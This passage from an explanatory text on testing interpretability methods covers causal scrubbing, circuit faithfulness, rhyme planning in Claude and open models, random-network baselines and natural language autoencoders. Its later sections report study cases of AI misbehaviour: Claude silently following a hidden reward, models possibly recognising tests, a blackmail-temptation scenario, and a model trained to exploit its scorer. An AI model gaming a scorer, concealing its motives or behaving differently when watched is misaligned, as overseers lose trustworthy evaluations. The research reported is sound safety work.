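A swap tests the parts of a network that an explanation mentions. Most explanations also imply that the other parts don't matter, which swapping one activation doesn't test. Suppose that in the adding network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each hold half of $c$, $h_3$ holds $a+b$, and the output is the sum of all three. Someone claims that $h_3$ holds $a+b$, $h_1$ holds $c$, and $h_2$ is irrelevant. Swapping $h_3$ gives the predicted answer every time, even though the account is wrong about $h_2$.

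Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The researcher first states which parts of the network matter and which fact about the input each one carries. The researcher then replaces each of these parts' activations with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those that share the relevant fact. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

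For the base (1, 2, 3), $h_3$ could take its value from (3, 0, 8), where $a+b$ is also 3, $h_1$ from (7, 7, 3), where $c$ is also 3, and the supposedly irrelevant $h_2$ from (5, 0, 9). The explanation predicts that the answer will still be 6, but the network gives 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9. Swapping $h_1$ by itself would have exposed the same mistake, but scrubbing tests everything at once, including parts nobody thought to swap. Researchers usually report how much of the performance is preserved on average over many inputs, and this average can be high even if the explanation fails completely on a few of them.

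The tests for circuits follow the same idea. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts a circuit as faithful if a researcher can ablate every connection outside it without changing how the model does the task. Let $m$ measure performance, for example how strongly the model prefers the right word to a wrong one. A common score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

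If the whole model scores 4.0, a fully ablated one scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.4, the circuit is 85% faithful.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses to perform the task. The simplest test is to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the rest still scores 3.0, three-quarters of the original score, there must be a second route that the account has missed. A more thorough test is to remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and check that both get worse by the same amount. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work on backup routes, describing a "hydra effect" in which other pathways compensate for an ablated one.

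Testing every connection separately is slow in a large model, so many researchers estimate the effects with gradients and then check the resulting circuit, which requires ablation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared two of these gradient methods and found that both produced circuits with most of the same components as trusted ones, but one method's circuits were less faithful. Resemblance to a known circuit is therefore poor evidence that a new one works. Several different circuits may also pass the ablation test equally well, so whether any of them is *the* explanation is a separate question.

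### A planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to test their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Their method starts with a replacement model, in which features that are easier to interpret replace the neurons in some of Claude's layers and approximate their output. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes this model in detail. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms wherever the replacement model differs from Claude, and copy Claude's attention weights without trying to explain them. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature affects later ones. Finally, they remove the weak nodes and arrows and group similar features by hand.

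The graph describes the replacement model, so it yields only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in Claude itself. They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, but they didn't preregister their predictions. They note that some of their checks could not have failed, because holding activations at chosen values up to a certain layer guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Claude's output.

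The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This was evidence against Anthropic's earlier guess that Claude wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

If those features were a plan, changing them at the line break should change how the line ended, and it did. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, "green" became a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They also tried the same change at other positions in the text, because injecting a feature for "green" might have made Claude more likely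 to say "green" wherever they did it. The change had an effect only at the line break.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a line without a comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". If the model chose its rhyme only at the last word, suppressing "rabbit" should not have changed the middle of the line.

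To measure how often this worked, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If both words were tried in every poem, making 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. One of the published successes ends in "hare", so either the count included near-synonyms or the example is in the wrong list. The "hare" ending also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word.

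Injecting a plan doesn't show how often Claude plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some words, and their evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Even for the quarter or so of prompts where the graphs gave satisfying insight, Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The correction terms have no readable meaning. The graphs also can't show why the model attends where it does, and in a study of antonyms in several languages, one crucial step seems to have worked by redirecting attention. In the same study, the researchers had to inject features at six times their natural strength to turn antonyms into synonyms. That result may not tell us much about what the features do at normal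 strength.

### Rhymes in 23 other models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments, because Claude's weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *What's the Plan?* and add that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples. They therefore tested 23 models with public weights, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and used a much simpler intervention.

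They took ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each group. From 85 of the lines they calculated a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two groups:

$$s = 1.5 \times \big(\text{average for the new rhyme} - \text{average for the old rhyme}\big)$$

They then added $s$ to the activations at a single position near the end of each of the other 20 lines, and let the model write the next line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. The main exceptions were a few small models that rhymed badly even without steering. The researchers chose the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, which somewhat inflates the results.

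The researchers also tested whether the model wrote the whole line to fit the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had prepared for the ending "trick", a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every …" should lead to that word more often than chance. All the models scored above chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as normal lines led to the old one.

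This is good evidence that models write towards a rhyme, but weaker evidence about where the plan is located. In most of the models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activation may make the model treat the line as if it had ended in a different word, as editing the prompt would. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so the mechanism reported in Claude may be one of several.

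For Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues went further and looked for the components that carry the plan forward. They found two attention heads, units that copy information from earlier positions in the text. They ran the model without steering, replaced only those two heads' activations with the ones they had under steering, and measured the model's preference for the new ending over the old one. In one couplet this preference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with it and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so the heads recovered

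$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. Two heads out of hundreds is an impressively specific answer, though four couplets are few. In the 66% case the patched model still preferred its original ending, so a large recovered share doesn't always mean that the output changes.

The researchers also tested planning outside poetry. They steered models between answers such as "eye" and "heart", and in all 23 models the use of "an" and "a" shifted to suit the new noun before the model wrote it. The two rhyming heads contributed little to this shift, so the claim that a model "plans" can refer to more than one mechanism.

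### The right effect by the wrong route

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how a patch along a direction in the activations can produce exactly the predicted output and still support a false explanation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for the base and 1 for the source, so it carries the information we care about, but no later layer reads it. The second number does control the output, but it is 0 for both inputs and only varies in some unrelated task. Copying either number alone does nothing. But if we patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives

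$$h' = (-1, 0) + \big((2, 0)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number changes from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The patch carries over the difference in the first number, which switches on a route that the network never uses for this task. A search for the direction with the strongest effect could easily return this one, and a researcher would report that the network stores the information there and uses it.

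Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method of searching for directions, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition was too broad because it would also classify sensible and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but agreed that the examples had helped the field.

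The reply seems right that the definition is too broad. When a network spreads information over many neurons, some of it will usually lie in directions that the next layer doesn't use, and this doesn't make an explanation false. But the problem in the two-number example can still occur, so researchers need to check for it. One check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers use. In the example, that part is the second number, and patching it alone makes the effect disappear. Another check is to copy the whole activation, which in the example gives (1, 0) and also leaves the output unchanged. If the first check only reduces an effect, the result is harder to interpret.

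The steering vectors in the rhyming study are less vulnerable to this problem because they are calculated as differences between averages rather than found by searching for the strongest effect. In the two-number example, the difference between source and base is (2, 0), and adding any multiple of it would have no effect.

### When the inputs change

Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness. A feature can pass its tests on one kind of text and fail on another, like the refusal feature that worked in chats but not on ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the text used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder learns its features from the activations that this text produces, so training it on different text yields different features.

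A researcher who names a feature from a set of texts and then tests it on similar texts may never notice this. The label should also predict what happens on texts from a different source, and she should report the success rate for each source separately. The rhyming study tested its steering vectors on lines it hadn't used to calculate them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written all those lines, so we don't know how well the vectors would work on lines by human poets.

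## Could the same explanation have been found by chance?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to track the task.

A brain scan is divided into thousands of small cubes, each tested separately. If there are 8,000 cubes and noise alone passes the test once in 1,000 tries, about eight cubes will pass by chance. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each cube as the number of tests grows, but the salmon analysis left it out. The experiment gave readers reason to wonder whether any uncorrected result was just noise, though it didn't show that brain scans are worthless.

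*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025 (since revised), applies the same question to neural networks. In place of the salmon, it uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, so the network has learned nothing about films or feelings. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. They then found the main directions along which the activations varied at each layer and correlated them with the labels. Some of the correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive it.

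A probe trained to predict the label from the activations also did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't seen. This result probably isn't due to chance. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. In that case the probe, not the network, has learned something about film reviews, and correcting for the number of tests won't reveal the mistake.

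### Comparing a network with random copies

The paper's remedy is to treat the random network as a baseline:

1. Choose a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question.
2. Apply the explanation method to the real network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
3. Apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies and record their scores.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

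Suppose a probe is 81% accurate on the trained network, and 4 of 99 random copies reach 81% or more. Then $p = (1+4)/(99+1) = 0.05$, where the added 1s count the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one of 100 interchangeable networks, with a 5 in 100 chance of ranking in the top five. The number of copies limits how strong the evidence can be, since $p$ can't fall below 0.05 with 19 copies or 0.01 with 99.

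The paper goes slightly too far in saying that no dead-salmon results can remain if the copies have fully random weights. At a threshold of 0.05, a network that has learned nothing will still pass one time in 20, and a researcher who tests 12 layers separately gives it 12 chances to pass.

Still, the test rules out many findings. The researchers trained sentiment probes on the real BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and compared them with probes on 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but so can random layers, because words carry much of it by themselves and random layers preserve it.

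Different null models answer different questions:

| Null model | What it keeps | What we learn by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the inputs | Training made a difference |
| Word embeddings kept, other weights random | The trained list of numbers for each word | The later layers add something |
| Partly trained copy | Whatever it had learned by then | Later training made a difference |
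| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The method doesn't fit any labelling equally well |

The researchers used the second of these to test whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, builds a map of the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations on their names. From the word embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers kept it slightly higher, and the last few did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but a comparison with a fully random network would also have credited them with geography that was already in the embeddings.

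This is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because a false explanation can pass it. The bank's model, which decides by postcode, may well represent postcodes more cleanly after training than before. Since income varies by postcode, a probe for income would then score higher on the trained model than on all 99 random copies, and the false claim "the model uses income" would pass with $p = 0.01$. Passing the test rules out only the possibility that the method would have scored as well on an untrained network.

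### Readable features in random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used random weights to test heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did the same for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three random versions of each model. The first version was the model before any training. The second had all its weights redrawn at random, with the same average and spread as the trained weights. The third was redrawn in the same way but kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

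Each autoencoder was scored on a sample of 100 of its features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read texts that activated each feature and wrote a description. It was then given texts with certain words marked and judged, from the description, whether those were the words that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models did worse.

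One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers" in a text about tennis coaching, in another about medical simulators and in an advert for running shoes. It tracks a word regardless of meaning. The likely reason is that a random network preserves structure already in its input. If an input $x$ is a mixture of a few items from a long list, we can write $x = Dz$, where $z$ is nearly all zeros. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ produces

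$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a mixture of the same few items. The simple rule applied after the multiplication spoils this equality, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments the outputs of random networks still had this structure, sometimes more clearly than the inputs.

Defenders of autoencoders can reasonably reply that the autoencoder has described the random network correctly, because "This feature responds to the word 'trainers'" is a true statement about that network. Heap and colleagues largely accept this. The mistake would be to take a high average score as evidence of learned concepts. Their paper's change of title reflects this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists it as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which emphasised the autoencoders, whereas the current title identifies the scores as the problem.

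Trained networks also differ from random ones in a way the average score doesn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. This variety increased in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some features of trained models responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions well, as we would expect of features that represent concepts. The measure is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is.

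Earlier studies had found larger differences. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that description scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts needn't be rare in the input, whereas many concepts in language are. Researchers have to make the comparison with a random network for each kind of model, because the result from one doesn't carry over to another.

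### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions look safer, because they change the network itself. Researchers usually search for a straight direction to swap, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a straight one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible function $\phi$. The researcher converts the activations with $\phi$, swaps some of the resulting numbers between the two runs, and converts them back:

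$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the ordinary swap along straight directions. If $\phi$ is a neural network, it can separate information that the studied network stores in a complicated form.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. With a complicated enough $\phi$, *any* program that solves a task matches *any* network that solves it, and the swaps agree every time. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. It also assumes that every output remains reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the program's steps in the right order. They argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

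The proof works because the activations identify the input. So $\phi$ can map each input's activations to the value that the program would hold at that step. In the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$ can turn any combination of these values into activations that lead to the program's answer. The match then reflects the program that someone has in effect built into $\phi$, regardless of what the network does.

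Their experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed program works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible $\phi$, the swaps matched this program 100% of the time in models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a smaller random-weight network that compared pairs of objects, the match was over 80%. If 99 random copies all score 100%, the formula gives $p = (1+99)/100 = 1$, so a perfect score on the trained model is no evidence for the program.

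Allowing only straight directions can reduce the risk of finding a mechanism that isn't there. In the 410-million-parameter model, these directions came close to a perfect score only after training, when the model could do the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't, so researchers who use it may miss a real mechanism.

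They also raise an objection to their own theorem. The $\phi$ in the proof relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, so it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. The experiments weaken this objection because they scored $\phi$ on examples kept out of its training. The search did fail for one program, which first copies an object and then does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed at about 50%, apparently because $\phi$ was too small. A test offers little protection if false programs fail it only when the search runs out of capacity. Running the same search on random copies is a better safeguard, and it would have exposed the perfect scores above.

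### Too many explanations that fit

Even if an explanation beats every random copy, other explanations may beat the copies by just as much. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one value. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be identifiable.

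One problem is underspecification, where several explanations fit the data and the data don't show which is right. The neuron that might encode "doctor" or "male" was an example. Restricting the kinds of explanation we accept can help, as can finding cases where the explanations disagree.

The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms and each is enough to produce the output. In the paper's minimal example, a network has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ passes the usual ablation test, because the output stays correct when we set $B$ to zero. The circuit containing only $B$ passes too. Choosing the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it rules out the correct account, which includes both neurons, and leaves a tie between two incomplete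 ones.

Forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 settles the question:

| Proposed circuit | Passes ablation test | Output predicted if $A$ is forced to 1 | Output predicted if $B$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| *What the network does* | | 1 | 1 |

Real networks also have backup routes, which produce the hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues reported this effect in 2023. They found that ablating a part could leave the output unchanged, even when other evidence indicated that the part was important.

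In the example above, both neurons are active all along, but a backup may instead become active only after the ablation. In that case, the first part did produce the original output, and an explanation that names only that part is correct for ordinary runs. Recording the backup's activations before and after the ablation would distinguish the two cases. In both cases, a researcher can predict that removing both parts should damage the output even though removing only one doesn't.

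### Eighty-five circuits for one task

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network, and found 85 that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for the logical operations each neuron in a circuit could be performing. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

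They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate programs and searching for places in the network that could hold each program's steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each program.

One neuron in another of their XOR networks can be read in two ways. Judging by the cut-offs they list, its activation is high when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron signals "not both" if we put the dividing line between the two lower levels, and "neither" if we put it between the two higher levels and reinterpret the later neurons to match. Both readings force three levels into a yes or no. A rough count of the inputs that are 1 would describe the neuron better, so some of the ambiguity comes from allowing only logical operations as explanations.

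When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, presumably because fewer neurons were left idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

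These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. They must include many circuits that differ by only a connection or two, and few people would call those rival theories. XOR also has just four possible inputs, which gives only 16 pairs for an interchange test. A richer task would provide more chances to rule out false explanations. But a larger network also has more room for alternative explanations, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. Nobody can search a large language model exhaustively, so its total is unknown.

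### Is there one true mechanism?

Some researchers take the realist view that a network runs a particular algorithm, which they aim to discover. This aim may seem hopeless if thousands of incompatible algorithms pass every test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by simplicity and other virtues. That helps in many cases, but simplicity gives no reason to prefer neuron $A$ or neuron $B$, because they are exact duplicates.

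Others judge an explanation by whether it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic option and point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position and makes it more exact. A researcher has to state which questions the explanation $e$ should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure an error $D$. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error over those questions $q$:

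$$L(e) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is $1 - L$ when the questions are swaps and every mismatch counts as one error. Once these choices are fixed, the answer depends on the network and not on the researcher's taste. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and the paper's only safeguard is that she must publish her choices. The paper adds that asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique. If several explanations match the network perfectly on every question, removing a question rules out none of them and may admit others.

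The counting results show that we can't conclude an account is *the* mechanism just because it passes our test. They don't refute realism, since in the two-neuron example there was a fact about how the network worked, and asking better questions revealed it. If two accounts predict different results for some possible intervention, a researcher can test them by trying it. If they predict the same results for every intervention, choosing between them makes no difference to anyone who wants to predict or change the network, and a realist who insists that only one is true needs some other kind of evidence.

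In practice, the danger is that an auditor stops testing too early. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant if either her postcode or her phone's area code belongs to certain districts. An auditor who changes only the postcode of an applicant who meets both conditions will see no effect and may conclude that the model doesn't use postcodes. Another auditor may find that a rule based on postcode alone reproduces nearly every refusal and advise the bank to remove postcodes from the model, but it would still refuse most of the same people because of their area codes.

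## Can a plain-language description of a model's internals be checked?

An auditor would find the second route through the bank's model much sooner if some part of the network were labelled "area code". Researchers have tried to generate such labels automatically, first for single neurons and more recently for whole activations. Anyone can read these descriptions, but they need testing as much as heatmaps and circuits do.

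### Labels for single neurons

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages of text with a neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short label for what the neuron seemed to respond to. GPT-4 then received only the label and other passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each word. The label's score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. A label can fail this test, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly.

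A label with a high score can still be wrong. According to Šekrst and Geld, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that merely accompanies it. A label of the second kind may fail when the text changes.

Huang and colleagues ran two harder tests on OpenAI's labels later that year. They first checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. Suppose a neuron labelled "kings" is active on 40 of 50 texts about kings, and also on 60 texts about other things. It misses a fifth of the texts about kings, and most of the texts that activate it are about something else. They then intervened on the neurons to see whether this changed how the model handled the concept in the label. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the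 causal effect that the labels implied.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had found one source of such errors in 2021. They read the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, and repeated this on several datasets. The same neuron could appear to detect one simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, so its top sentences may share a theme that is only a small part of what the neuron responds to.

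Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, and a test that takes less compute has largely replaced word-by-word prediction. A judge model reads the label and decides which of several texts, or which marked words, activated the feature. Heap and colleagues used a similar test when they found that labels for a large untrained network scored about as well as labels for the trained one. Like OpenAI's score, this kind of test checks whether a label predicts when a feature is active. It doesn't involve changing the feature to see how the model responds.

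### From an activation to English and back

A label summarises how one neuron or feature behaves across many texts. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation from one position in one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the method, which they developed at Anthropic:

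1. Run the model under study on a text and save its activation $h$ at one layer and one position.
2. Feed $h$ to the verbaliser, a copy of the model that accepts an activation where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. Feed $z$ to the reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. The reconstructor returns an estimate, $\hat{h}$.
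4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small, and adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

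This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could invent a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The descriptions are in fluent English because the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting too far from that starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

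### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. To test this, the researchers edited one description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to Claude's activation at the line break:

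$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit might only have made Claude more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment addresses this possibility. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd answers much more often, although the edit contained no odd numbers. Changing the activations at random had less effect.

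In another case, the descriptions led to a discovery that could be checked against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and in one conversation before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

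Nobody could check as directly whether the descriptions show that a model suspects it is being tested, which is their most important application. A model that recognises a test for dangerous behaviour may behave better than usual. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each of Claude's responses and flagged the response if the description of any position mentioned being tested. This method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made the questions more realistic, and it changed in the expected direction when they steered Claude towards or away from recognising tests. But in a scenario that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated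 suspicion less often than Claude's own text did. Even the descriptions of positions right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

The researchers also set up an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that their colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers. Its habits included putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the scoring program, so an auditor can't assume that something is absent from the model because the descriptions don't mention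 it.

The announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but both it and the paper report errors in the method. One description of the carrot poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. False claims about the text were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at neighbouring positions was more likely to be true. Anthropic adds that mistakes about Claude's reasoning are harder to verify than mistakes about the text, which are easy to catch. The researchers therefore use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and look for other evidence.

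### Enough to identify, not enough to explain

Šekrst and Geld object that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description is no evidence that the description explains anything. They imagine a description that says the activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the activation. If someone replaced the second part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would change only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstruction. They compare the description to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up, but who may be wrong about what he did that night.

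They find support in one of Anthropic's own results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstructions more than removing false ones. But removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated false one, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the topic. The first result therefore may not show that the reconstructor rewards truth. All of the deleted claims were about the text rather than what the model was doing with it.

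An experiment by Zhang and Turner provides stronger evidence for this. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that the two ended up with nearly equal reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68. A judge model found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% at the start of training, and 0.7% of the second's.

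Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed Claude's behaviour, which could suggest that the words in a description must mean something. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words pick out a state that affects the output. But they point out that the evidence for this comes from steering the model, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading phrase that picked out the same state. They also doubt that the experiment reveals a belief, since Claude might respond to the altered activation as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers.

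This seems right about the score, but it doesn't apply to the rhyme or the Russian replies, for which the researchers found other evidence. It matters most for claims that a model suspects it is being tested. Claude's activations differ between tests and real use, but the cause could be the artificial style of the questions or the benchmark format. Giving Claude real requests in benchmark format would help separate these possibilities.

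Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the NLA itself. An auditor edits a doubtful clause in the description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the score was not evidence for the clause, and she should mark it as unverified. If they differ, she can steer the model with the difference between them and see whether it behaves as the clause implies.

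### One false word

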